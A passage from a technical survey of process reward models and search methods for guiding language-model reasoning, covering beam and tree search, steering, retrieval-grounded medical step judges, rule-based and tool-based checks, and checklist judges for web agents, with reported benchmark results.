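Random resampling doesn't guarantee variety either. If the judge scores one early step far above the rest, copies of it soon fill the set. Giannone and colleagues found that a common mathematics judge overrates partial solutions in this way. They measure the remaining variety by the effective sample size, 1 / Σw², where w is each particle's share of the weight. It equals N, the number of particles, when the shares are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. When it falls below half of N, their method makes the resampling probabilities more even. On 128 MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-weight policy, this change raised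 accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4%, a difference of eight problems, while beam search reached 62.5%.

They also test a look-ahead, in which the policy writes one further step for each particle. The program multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score, then discards the step. In the beam example, if the policy writes the better continuation of each, W's weight becomes 0.34 × 0.4 = 0.14 and X's becomes 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.25, so X overtakes W. The look-ahead requires generating an extra step for every particle.

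### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search and particle sampling only move forward. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree of steps, so it can return to a branch that it neglected earlier. The survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, describes how developers have adapted it to language models. Each round has four phases:

1. Selection. Starting from the question, the program walks down the tree and chooses one existing step at each level.
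2. Expansion. At the end of that path, the policy writes one or more new steps.
3. Evaluation. A judge scores the new partial trace, or the policy completes it and a checker scores the answer.
4. Backup. The program updates the visit counts and quality estimates of every step on the path.

The selection rule has to balance steps that have done well against steps that it has hardly tried. A standard formula adds a bonus for neglect to the average result Q:

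Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of visits to the step, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited W three times with an average of 0.65, and X once with an average of 0.60. With c = 1, W scores 0.65 + 0.68 = 1.33 and X scores 0.60 + 1.18 = 1.78, so the search tries X next despite its lower average.

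The backup rule depends on the task. According to Wei and colleagues' survey, mathematics systems usually average or add up the results. Code generators take the maximum, because one program that passes the tests is enough. Systems that retrieve documents often take the minimum, which scores a chain of reasoning by its weakest step. Mathematics systems typically run 16 to 128 rounds on trees 8 to 20 steps deep. Tree search is harder to run in parallel than beam search because every selection uses statistics from earlier rounds.

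The survey recommends tree search mainly for tasks with a reliable check on the final result, such as unit tests, and calls the evaluation of knowledge tasks fragile when scores are noisy. A medical question has no such check during the search because the system does not have the correct answer. Every average in the tree would be computed from the judge's scores, so revisiting a branch would not reveal an error that the judge makes each time.

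### Where to cut the text

All these procedures depend on where one step ends and the next begins. Sohn and colleagues let the policy number its own steps. They also prompt it not to analyse individual answer options in a single step and to finish with a fixed phrase that names the chosen option. How the policy divides its steps affects the score. If it splits one claim into two steps that each score 0.9, the claim adds 1.8 to the total instead of 0.9. If it puts a true and a false sentence into the same step, a single score has to cover both. Shorter steps let the search intervene earlier, but they increase the number of candidates and can produce fragments such as "Posterior urethral valves cause", which are neither true nor false.

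Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, cut the text into chunks of equal length, usually 20 tokens, and use no trained judge at all. A small model writes k candidate chunks. A larger model reads them and computes how probable it finds each token, and the search greedily keeps the chunk with the highest average log-probability. A second version subtracts the small model's own average log-probability:

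score = average log π_large − average log π_small

Suppose the typical token in one chunk has probability 0.6 under the large model and 0.7 under the small one, while the typical token in a second chunk has probability 0.5 under the large model and 0.4 under the small one. The simple rule selects the first chunk. The contrastive rule selects the second because its typical token is more probable under the large model than under the small one. The contrastive rule was better by two to three percentage points on average.

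Candidate steps must be equal in length because the scores favor longer ones. When Chegini and Feizi divided solutions into natural steps, the large model assigned longer steps a higher average probability per token, probably because the later words of a sentence are easier to predict than its opening. Averaging therefore doesn't make steps of different lengths comparable, and a search over natural steps would tend to choose long candidates whether or not they were good. Chunks of 10 or 20 tokens worked about equally well, while chunks of 100 did worse on all three problem sets in the comparison.

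With 32 candidates per chunk, a 1.5-billion-parameter model guided by a 32-billion-parameter one solved 68.8% of the MATH problems, against 63.0% for majority voting and 69.8% for greedy search with a trained 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM). On GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 83.9% with guidance, 56.0% with majority voting and 77.3% with the PRM search. In a few settings, guidance during generation solved more problems than a perfect judge could have by choosing among k finished, independent samples (71.3% against 70.5% for Llama with eight candidates).

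The same likelihoods worked badly on complete solutions. On MATH, best-of-N accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as N rose from 8 to 32. Chegini and Feizi attribute this to timing, but complete solutions also vary in length, so the length bias may explain part of the decline.

The practical case for the method is weaker than these gains suggest. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-weight model was right 94.8% of the time when it wrote a single answer itself, using about 164 tokens. When it instead scored eight candidates per chunk for the small model, it had to read roughly 1,400 tokens per problem, and the small model reached 85.7%. Reading tokens in parallel is faster than writing them one by one, but it still takes compute. All the tests were in mathematics, and the score measures plausibility rather than evidence, so a false medical sentence in confident textbook prose could score very well.

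### Steering tokens and hidden states

The smallest possible step is a single token. Token-level reweighting, which Mudgal and colleagues used in controlled decoding, shifts the probabilities of the possible next tokens according to a learned value model's estimate of the final reward, rather than writing several continuations and picking one. Scoring a whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, would be far too slow, so implementations score only the k most probable tokens. Even then, the value model has to run at every position.

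Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, intervene only where the policy is undecided. They measure this by the entropy of its next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p log p

The method uses the value model only when the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models. If one token has probability 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is 0.13, so the value model isn't used. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28, so it is. Choosing positions by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, steering only the opening tokens or using the model's attention patterns.

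Most models did best with 20 to 80% of their tokens steered. Steering about 20% was usually enough to match best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering every token sometimes lowered quality, probably because each intervention also introduces the value model's errors, which do the most harm where the policy's uncertainty is low.

These experiments measured harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, mostly with an automatic reward model. They did not measure step-by-step reasoning. On factual questions, the gate can miss errors to which the policy assigns high probability. For example, if the policy gives 97% probability to the word that completes a false claim about urethral valves, the entropy is low and the value model is not applied. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens strongly affect later text.

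*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the weights frozen, but its method changes the model's activations as well as selecting among responses. At each position, the method adds a small correction to the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far just before the network's last layer. It starts with corrections of zero, samples K complete responses, scores them, and adjusts the corrections so that tokens from above-average responses become more probable. After N such rounds, it returns the best response found. It needs only outcome rewards, but it generates K × N responses for every prompt, 256 or 1,024 in the experiments.

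To keep corrections from distorting the output, the method penalizes each one according to how much it changes the token probabilities. It doesn't use the correction's size, because some large corrections barely affect the output and some small ones change it completely. When each method generated the same number of responses, this one had the highest average reward in five of seven comparisons and tied with best-of-N in a sixth. On a set of programming problems, a 1.2-billion-parameter model's solutions passed 73.9% of the unit tests, compared with 70.3% with best-of-N.

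The method is "minimally invasive" relative to other ways of altering activations. For the smallest model, Entesari and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the original policy of 47.5 with the penalty, 162 without it, and 304 for a rival method. Choosing the best of 256 responses from the unaltered model gives a divergence of at most 4.5. The comparison is rough because they measured divergence on text written by the original model, but the altered policy is clearly much further from the original than selection is.

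## Grounding the reward in retrieved evidence

A judge without retrieved evidence can rate a well-written false sentence as true, so Sohn and colleagues' Process Reward Agents method retrieves new medical documents for the judge at each step.

### From a candidate step to a score

Suppose the policy proposes the false second step of the amniotic fluid example, "Posterior urethral valves cause polyhydramnios." The program forms a search query from the question and the last two steps of the partial trace, which here are the first step and the proposed second step. Because the query includes the proposed step, a different candidate, such as one about duodenal atresia, can retrieve different documents. Including the earlier step helps when a candidate refers to "this condition" without naming it.

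The query goes to four corpora: medical textbooks, clinical practice guidelines, a collection on rare diseases, and StatPearls, an online library of review articles for clinicians. The search tool, MedCPT, was trained on search logs from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Its retriever converts the query and each document into a list of numbers and finds the closest matches. This is fast because the documents' numbers can be computed in advance, but it compares only these numerical summaries of the texts. The retriever returns 200 candidates from each corpus, 800 in all. A slower reranker then processes the query together with each candidate and ranks all 800 together, and the program keeps the top 64.

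The judge, a model with four billion weights, receives these documents, the question with its answer options, the earlier steps and the candidate. Its prompt asks whether the last step is logically coherent, medically sound and consistent with the evidence. The judge answers with the token 1 or 0, and the reward comes from the raw scores, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, that it gives to these two tokens:

r = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁))

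If the judge is given a passage stating that the valves lead to too little fluid, it might produce ℓ₁ = −1.2 and ℓ₀ = 1.2, which gives a reward of 0.08. The reward doesn't show which of the three requirements the step failed or which of the 64 documents was decisive.

Med-PRM, the earlier medical judge, searches far less often. Yun and colleagues build one query from the question and a complete trace. They take 100 candidates from each of the same four kinds of corpus, keep 32 and cut the text at 3,072 tokens to fit the judge's input. When the system answers a question, it builds the query from a random one of the policy's traces and apparently uses the retrieved documents to judge the others too. If the chosen trace supports a diagnosis of urethral valves, a trace that supports duodenal atresia may have to be judged on passages about the urinary tract. In training, the query contains a correct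 trace, so the judge may also be trained on better documents than it gets later. The advantage is that Med-PRM needs only one search per question, while a six-step beam search may need 384.

### Why the policy does not see the documents

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation puts the documents in the policy's prompt. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured how this can make answers worse. Eighteen medical experts examined answers by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of licensing exams. Adding 16 retrieved passages to GPT-4o's prompt lowered the share of its answers without a factual error from 68% to 62%. Llama tended to omit essential facts that no passage contained. Its completeness score on those facts was 39.4% with retrieval, against 46.7% without it.

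Some of the errors came directly from the passages. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used this dose but did not examine its safety. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama included material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

The same kind of retrieval can also help. On 2,019 dermatology records, it added 8.2 percentage points to the rate at which Llama's first diagnosis matched the documented one. But GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, lost 5.0 points on published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what common medical corpora contain, so the retrieved passages add little and can still mislead.

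When only the judge reads the retrieved documents, an irrelevant passage can distort a score, but the policy cannot copy text from it into the answer. The policy's prompt also does not depend on the corpus. A developer can replace the policy without retraining the judge, or update the judge and its documents without changing the policy.

A judge that trusts a bad passage will reject true steps, and if retrieval returns that passage for every candidate that states the truth, the search may drop them all. The ibuprofen study could also lead a judge to approve the false claim about the safest dose. The judge can't give the policy facts it lacks, and the policy's explanation can't cite the evidence because the policy never read it. A developer could store the 64 documents with each score, but a doctor checking the answer would still have to work out which ones mattered.

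Alternatively, the policy can be trained to use documents well. *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that searches up to three times and summarises what it finds before giving a diagnosis. During training, a frozen reference model is used to measure how much the documents and summaries raise the average log-probability per token of the correct diagnosis. If the typical token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the gain is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. The training turns these gains into rewards and uses them to update the policy's weights, so the policy is no longer frozen.

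Miao and colleagues chose this measure because they distrust rewards from a larger teacher model, since the teacher's medical competence limits the quality of those rewards. The objection applies to Process Reward Agents, whose judge learned from labels supplied by a larger model. That model also had the retrieved documents in its prompt, so it depended less on memory, but it still had to interpret them correctly.

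### Learning when to search

If each of the 64 candidates in a round has its own search, the reranker has to process 64 × 800 = 51,200 query-document pairs before the policy can continue. Many of these searches are probably unnecessary, because a step that only repeats a finding from the question can be judged without a textbook. Sohn and colleagues therefore trained a version of the judge that also decides whether to search.

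The training labels come from the teacher, a model with 235 billion weights. It judges each step twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without them. For each pass, the program computes a margin, the log-probability of "correct" minus the log-probability of "incorrect":

m = log p(correct) − log p(incorrect), without documents

m_d = the same difference, with documents

Δm = m − m_d

A margin of zero means that the teacher finds both verdicts equally probable. The step receives the label "search" if the size of the shift, |Δm|, exceeds the median over all the training data, and "reward" otherwise, which means that the judge should score it without searching. The following figures are invented, with a median of 1.0:

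| Step | p(correct) without documents | p(correct) with documents | m | m_d | Size of shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fluid volume is well above normal. | 0.97 | 0.98 | 3.48 | 3.89 | 0.42 | Reward |
| Posterior urethral valves cause polyhydramnios. | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −2.94 | 3.35 | Search |
| Duodenal atresia stops swallowed fluid from passing through the gut. | 0.990 | 0.999 | 4.60 | 6.91 | 2.31 | Search |
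| The mother's diabetes is an unlikely cause here. | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.81 | Reward |

The first two labels are sensible, but the other two show a weakness of the rule. In the third row, the teacher accepts the step with or without the documents, but the shift is large because log-odds change quickly when a probability is close to 1. In the fourth row, the documents reverse the verdict, but the shift is below the threshold. A rule that checked whether the verdict changed would change both labels.

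Because the threshold is the median, about half of all steps also receive the label "search", whatever the subject. The threshold picks out the steps on which documents matter most, but it can't show how many steps need them. The teacher also sees the correct answer to the exam question in both passes. Even without documents, it can often identify a step heading for urethral valves as wrong, whereas the judge, which has no answer key, might need to search. The labels therefore probably understate how often a small judge needs evidence.

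In use, this judge first reads the step without documents and produces a search score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the program retrieves documents and the judge scores the step again with them. Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on MedQA. Accuracy generally fell with less searching, but at the best thresholds the system matched, and sometimes slightly exceeded, the accuracy of more frequent searching. They picked out these thresholds using the same accuracy results, so some of the advantage may be luck, and a hospital would have to fix its threshold in advance.

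For the main results in Process Reward Agents, Sohn and colleagues set the search label to 1 for every training step, and the system retrieved documents before every score rather than selectively. The reported accuracies therefore come from the setting that uses the most computation.

The same problem arises for models that run their own searches. *HiPRAG* trains such models with rewards for individual steps, and reports that unnecessary searches fell from over 27% in earlier systems to 2.3%, while missed searches also became rarer. This training changes the policy, whereas the controller in Process Reward Agents is part of the judge.

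Margin shifts also suggest where evidence matters. The average shift grows towards the later steps in traces that end in the right answer and shrinks in those that end in a wrong one. Documents have little effect at the last step, which usually just names an option. Correct traces also show larger shifts than incorrect ones at every level of difficulty, especially on questions that the policy rarely answers correctly.

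Sohn and colleagues suggest that the teacher can detect errors in faulty reasoning without outside evidence. A simpler explanation is that the teacher's prompt includes the correct answer. As an incorrect trace approaches the wrong option, the teacher can detect that it contradicts this answer, so documents have little left to change. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the measurement without the answer in the teacher's prompt.

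### What the retriever fails to find

A judge can use evidence only if the retriever finds it. Kim and colleagues tested how well MedCPT, the retriever that Process Reward Agents uses, finds relevant evidence. For each of their 200 questions, they listed the facts that an adequate answer must contain. Medical students then checked MedCPT's top 16 passages against each fact and counted a passage as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one.

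| | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential facts found in the 16 passages | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Retrieval was worst on exam-style questions, the type on which Sohn and colleagues trained and mainly tested their judge. This is probably because these questions describe a patient and leave the reader to infer the disease, so a search for similar text finds passages about the symptoms but misses the fact needed to tell one diagnosis from another.

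These rates don't apply directly to Process Reward Agents. Kim and colleagues searched with the question alone and kept 16 passages, while Process Reward Agents adds the latest reasoning steps to the query and retrieves 64 documents. Those steps name the disease under discussion, and 64 documents should cover more of the relevant evidence than 16. The extra documents also bring in more irrelevant text, which the judge has to learn to ignore.

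Kim and colleagues used the model's own step-by-step answer as the search query and a trained filter to remove irrelevant passages. On 27 clinical cases, the share of essential facts among the top eight passages rose from 33.6% to 41.1%, but the number of cases with no relevant passages rose from five to six. In one child's case, the model first suggested parvovirus B19. Searching on that suggestion did not retrieve the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.

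A judge is less exposed to this kind of error than a model writing the answer. To assess a step about parvovirus, the judge needs documents about parvovirus, which may show that the patient's findings don't fit. Those documents won't suggest ehrlichiosis, so that diagnosis has to come from one of the policy's 64 candidates.

Filtering is difficult too. Kim and colleagues trained their filter on 3,200 passages that experts labelled. It reached an F1 score of 0.62, where 1 means keeping every relevant passage and nothing else. GPT-4o, without training for the task, scored 0.44. Even with the filter, 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited in the clinical cases were irrelevant.

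The choice of corpus also mattered. Kim and colleagues combined 23.9 million PubMed articles with StatPearls, textbooks, Wikipedia and 723,000 guideline passages from nine organisations. With their improved retrieval, only the full combination helped on every type of question. Wikipedia and the medical reference works, each used alone, lowered accuracy on the published clinical cases. Process Reward Agents draws on reference works and guidelines but not the PubMed articles. That may be enough for exam questions about established medicine, but the corpus could lack the evidence for a question that depends on a recent trial.

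### Outdated and conflicting guidance

Even a relevant passage can mislead if a newer guideline has replaced it. In Sohn and colleagues' work, the judge's prompt numbers the documents but has no field for the date or the issuing body. Unless a passage itself mentions them, the judge can't prefer this year's recommendation to one from ten years ago. The policy isn't a dependable source for these details either. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested eight language models on guidelines from nine regions of the world and found that they could often recognise a relevant guideline but struggled to give its title or source. The corpus therefore has to store each document's date and issuing body.

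A record of which documents are current introduces another problem, because such records have gaps. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested language-model judges on internet standards, for which the publisher keeps a complete list of replacements. Each judge saw an answer citing a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its successor. In one condition the judge also saw a record from which the researchers had deleted the replacement, so that the old standard appeared to be in force. In another, a warning accompanied the record, stating that it was incomplete. Of 24 such errors, the judges caught:

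| Judge | Texts alone | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than with no record. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost detections. Adding the warning restored them for three of the judges, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 again called 8 of 48 valid standards obsolete because a newer document had updated them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning seems to make judges disregard the record rather than weigh it against the texts.

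The experiment used short abstracts, and nobody has shown that medical judges behave the same way, but it suggests caution about attaching labels such as "current" to guideline passages. When the record is correct, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 errors, but a simple program could catch about as many by using the record to remove replaced documents before the search.

Removing old documents doesn't help when two current guidelines disagree. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes such a conflict over chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, rules out cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment. IQWiG, its German counterpart, appraised the same clinical trial differently and reports a short-term benefit. If a policy writes that this therapy is an appropriate treatment, a judge would probably give a low score with the NICE passage at the top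 of its documents and a higher score with the IQWiG passage there. A middling score could reflect either the judge's uncertainty or the disagreement between the authorities.

Chen handles this with a conflict registry, a text file that lists four known disputes and each guideline's position on them. If a question involves a listed dispute and the retrieved passages support different positions, the program instructs the answering model to present both positions with their sources. A clinical expert can edit the file when a guideline changes, without any retraining. On questions about conflicts, the system scored 92.5%, compared with 86.2% for a version without this adjustment and 87.6% for the same language model with no documents.

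A small language model assigned those scores. In a blind comparison across all question types, three medical graduate students rated the system at 93.6% and the plain language model at 94.1%, so the system's overall advantage disappeared. The registry also covers only disputes that someone has already noticed.

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) examines how guidelines may contradict each other when a patient has several diseases. It attributes these conflicts mainly to the fragmentation of the organisations that write guidelines, and proposes rewriting recommendations as condition-action pairs so that a program can look for contradictions before any model reads them.

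A developer could restrict a step judge's corpus to the guidelines that apply at the user's hospital. The judge would then reward steps that follow local practice, but it would also hide disagreement between guidelines from doctors who might want to know about it. Different hospitals would need different corpora, and the same step could rightly receive different scores at each.

Exam questions hardly test any of this, because they have one accepted answer and mostly concern settled knowledge. Before guideline-based systems support live decisions, the review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends tests of source coverage, retrieval accuracy, faithful citation and version control, and a further test after the guidelines change. For a step judge, a simple version of that last test could be to replace a guideline in the corpus, keep the judge's weights fixed, and check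 whether its scores for the affected steps change in the right direction.

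## Grounding the reward in rules, tools and task checklists

A judge that reads retrieved passages still has to work out what they imply for a step, and it can get this wrong. For some tasks, a program can do part of that work because the field has fixed decision rules, a calculator can test the claim, or someone has specified exactly what each action requires. For other tasks, such as shopping on a website, the judge needs a list of what the user wants done.

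### Decision rules from a guideline

Systematic reviews combine the results of many clinical trials. Before relying on a trial, reviewers assess its risk of bias, the danger that flaws in its design distorted the result. Guidelines divide this assessment into domains, such as randomisation, blinding and missing data, with set questions for each. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, turned nine domains into short traces in which every step has a fixed name and a fixed set of permitted answers. For randomisation, a program derives the verdict from four answers:

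1. If the trial report doesn't describe the randomisation, the risk is moderate.
2. Otherwise, if the method was not random, the risk is high.
3. Otherwise, if the sequence was predictable, the risk is moderate.
4. Otherwise, if the groups probably differed at the start, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise, the risk is low.

One entry in their data concerns a 2015 trial of stem cell transplantation for Crohn's disease. The annotation says that the report describes the randomisation, that a computer generated the sequence, that nobody enrolling patients could predict it, and that the groups were similar. The rules rate the risk as low, as the reviewers did.

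Now suppose that another trial gave the treatment to every second patient, which counts as non-random, and that a policy writes "random", "unpredictable", "no imbalance" and "low risk". The rules find no fault with this trace, because the verdict follows from the answers. The mistake is a factual one about the trial. To catch it, Pronesti and colleagues compare each step with a stored answer:

rₜ = w_name · (match of the step's name) + w_answer · (match of its answer)

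The weights are preset, and the total reward also includes a term for the final verdict. The matching is deterministic, but a language model with 405 billion parameters wrote the stored answers after seeing the trial report and the reviewers' verdict. Two master's students checked 20 of these traces and accepted 96.7% of the answers. The word "verifiable" in the method's name, Verifiable Process Reward Models, therefore describes the matching better than the stored answers.

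Pronesti and colleagues used the rewards only to train a policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 1,846 assessments from Cochrane systematic reviews, its accuracy was 32.9% before training, 81.5% after training on verdicts alone and 87.9% with step rewards added. On assessments from other reviews, the step rewards raised accuracy from 56.8% to 60.7%. The step rewards depended heavily on the verdict reward, and without it the trained model reached only 40.2%. The step rewards also made the reasoning more consistent. The trained model's verdict followed from its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the 405-billion-parameter model that wrote the labels.

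Learned judges did worse as a source of step rewards. The policy reached 78.2% with a prompted language model as the judge and 76.8% with Med-PRM, the medical judge that reads retrieved documents. The paper presents both as improvements on training with verdicts alone, but both are below the 81.5% it reports for that method. Med-PRM was trained on exam questions, so this is a hard test for it, but the result suggests that poor step rewards can be worse than none.

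Online use would need a replacement for the stored answers, which exist only for trials that reviewers have already assessed. For a new trial, a judge would have to read the report and check each answer as soon as the policy wrote it. The decision rules would work without an answer key. A program could drop any verdict that doesn't follow from the preceding answers, or compute the verdict itself and leave only the factual questions to the policy.

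### Tools that check a claim

In mathematics, *GroundedPRM* (2025) trains a judge on labels from two sources. Monte Carlo tree search generates many solutions and records how often each step leads to a right answer. An external tool, such as the computational question-answering service Wolfram Alpha, checks the step itself.

Suppose a policy writes "The solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 4" (an invented example). The program converts the sentence into a query, the tool returns 2 and 3, and the step fails the check. If the policy then uses only the smaller solution, its final answer may still be correct, so a reward based only on the search results could favor the false step. *GroundedPRM* combines the tool check and the search results into a single reward.

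The judge was trained on 40,000 automatically labelled samples, a tenth of the data used to train the best earlier judge with automatic labels. Its average score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, was up to 26% higher in relative terms. When used to guide generation in a greedy search, it outperformed judges trained on human labels. The tool is used only to produce the training labels, so a search with the finished judge relies on what the judge learned from them.

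A calculator checks only the calculation it is given. In the face mask problem described earlier, calculating 6 × 2 would confirm the model's result of 12 but miss the error, which is in how the model set up the problem.

Medicine has no equivalent of Wolfram Alpha, but a judge can use a search engine. Med-PRM receives all its documents before it starts. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verifier to search while it reasons. The verifier writes a query, reads the top three documents from a collection of PubMed abstracts and textbooks, and can search again before giving its verdict.

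Their worked example is an exam question about how a chemotherapy drug attacks cancer. A man with bladder cancer develops ringing in his ears a week after his first treatment, and the task is to identify how the drug responsible works. The policy's trace attributes the ringing to taxanes, a class of drugs that stabilise microtubules, part of a cell's internal skeleton. The verifier identifies cisplatin as part of the usual treatment for this cancer, searches for its side effects and confirms that it damages hearing. It then concludes that cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA, and gives the trace a 0.

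This verifier judges whole traces, and the experiments use it to rank finished outputs. A frozen seven-billion-parameter model wrote 32 traces for each question, the verifier discarded those it judged wrong, and a vote among the rest decided the answer. On MedQA, accuracy was 61.0% with a single trace, 66.4% with ordinary majority voting and 75.3% with the filtered vote. Choosing the trace with the highest verifier confidence gave 72.4%. With four traces per question the method reached 72.1%, while Med-PRM reached 70.0% with 32. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an eightfold saving, but they count only the policy's samples, not the text the verifier generates or the searches it runs. They also ran Med-PRM with their own retrieval settings, which supply three documents instead of the 32 it was designed for.

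The search tool contributed little. In a separate comparison, the policy reached 69.6% with a verifier trained without the tool and 70.5% with one trained with it. A medical policy reached 76.1% and 77.1%, respectively. The cisplatin example is consistent with this, since the verifier named the right drug before searching. Most of the gain seems to come from training a model to check medical reasoning, and much of that checking is solving the question again.

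The verifier would have to score partial traces to guide generation. But it was trained with only one label per finished trace, so it has never learned to judge an unfinished trace that is sound so far. The amount of computation is also an obstacle, because the six-step beam search described earlier would need 384 separate investigations, each with its own reasoning and possibly several searches.

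### Steps with computable validity

In a formal planning problem, a program can decide whether a step is allowed without any search engine or answer key. The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, describes a situation as a set of facts s. It describes each action a by the facts it requires, pre(a), the facts it makes false, del(a), and the facts it makes true, add(a). An action is valid if every required fact holds, and the program then computes the next situation:

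a is valid in s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and then s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Suppose block B is on block A, A is on a table, and a robot's hand is empty. The robot can pick up A only if nothing is on it, so "pick up A" is invalid. "Lift B off A" is valid, and afterwards the hand holds B and nothing is on A. "Pick up A" would still be invalid as the next step, but now because the hand is full.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses such planning problems to generate about a million reasoning steps as training data for judges. Existing collections of step labels are expensive, contain annotation errors and mostly cover mathematics. Pisano and Navigli report that judges trained with the planning data improved on both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning. Babelscape, the company behind the work, has released a judge trained on human labels for mathematics and the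 planning labels. It returns a reward for every step, so a developer could use it to rank finished traces or guide a search.

The exactness doesn't carry over to other subjects. When such a judge scores a sentence about the kidneys, no program computes the score, so it is again a learned guess. A judge can learn from planning data to recognize when a step ignores an earlier one, but the data contains no medical facts.

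*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with logic. Each step in the training data lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion, and is labeled by whether it is valid given the steps before it. The resulting judge ranks eight finished traces by their lowest step score.

A valid step can also be useless. For example, a robot can repeatedly lift B off A and put it back without breaking a rule. Guiding a planner online would therefore require a measure of progress as well, such as an estimate of how many actions remain before the goal.

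### Checklists for tasks without rules

A request to a web agent, a program that operates a browser for a user, rarely comes with formal rules. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained a judge that first turns the request into a checklist of subgoals and then scores each proposed action by the progress it makes on them. For each item, the judge gives probabilities for "yes", "in progress" and "no". The reward averages over the L items on the list, with half credit for partial progress:

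r = (1/L) · Σ [P(yes) + 0.5 · P(in progress)]

Suppose that a user wants the cheapest phone case under $20 in the shopping cart. The agent has searched for phone cases and now proposes to set the price filter to $20. With invented probabilities, the judgement might be:

| Checklist item | P(yes) | P(in progress) | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for phone cases | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Limit the price to $20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
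| Sort by price | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Put the cheapest one in the cart | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The reward is 1.86 / 4, or about 0.47. If the agent instead proposed typing the same search again, the second item might score only 0.10, and the reward would fall to 0.29. The judge writes an explanation before its verdicts, and the system averages five judgements.

For training, people carried out 851 tasks on real websites. Language models then proposed alternatives to the human actions, and filtering rules removed those that were probably just as good. This left about 9,500 good actions and 31,000 bad ones. In a test on simulated websites with one good and four bad actions at each step, the judge's eight-billion-parameter version used reference checklists and chose the good action at every step in 17 of 20 tasks. GPT-4o did so in 3 with the same kind of checklists. The judge got 16 tasks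 right when it wrote its own checklists. On a larger set of 121 tasks from unfamiliar kinds of websites, its success rate was 61.2% with reference checklists and 43.8% with its own, so checklist quality matters a great deal.

The reward guides generation. At each step, a frozen policy proposes 20 actions, the program keeps the five most frequent distinct ones, and the browser executes the one with the highest score. On 165 tasks in WebArena-lite, a set of simulated websites, the success rates were:

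| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion weights | 34.6% | 39.4% |

The smaller policy solved 57 tasks with the trained judge instead of 39. A prompted judge without a checklist lowered its success rate to 15.8%, well below the rate with no judge. The comparison with GPT-4o shows that a weak judge is unsafe to follow even when it has a checklist.

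Kim, Chae and colleagues found that the judge made three common kinds of error. It sometimes failed to foresee what an action would do, such as when it gave scrolling a low score even though the information was just below the visible part of the page. It misread the current state and let the agent repeat itself. It also invented checklist items, such as using a filter that the website didn't have. An invented item is particularly harmful because it distorts every later score for the task.

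### Irreversible actions

A system searching over text can discard a sentence without affecting the world, so it can write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the best. Kim, Chae and colleagues give the contrasting example of an agent that books a plane ticket. Eight attempts at the booking might buy eight non-refundable tickets, so the judge has to score an action before the browser executes it.

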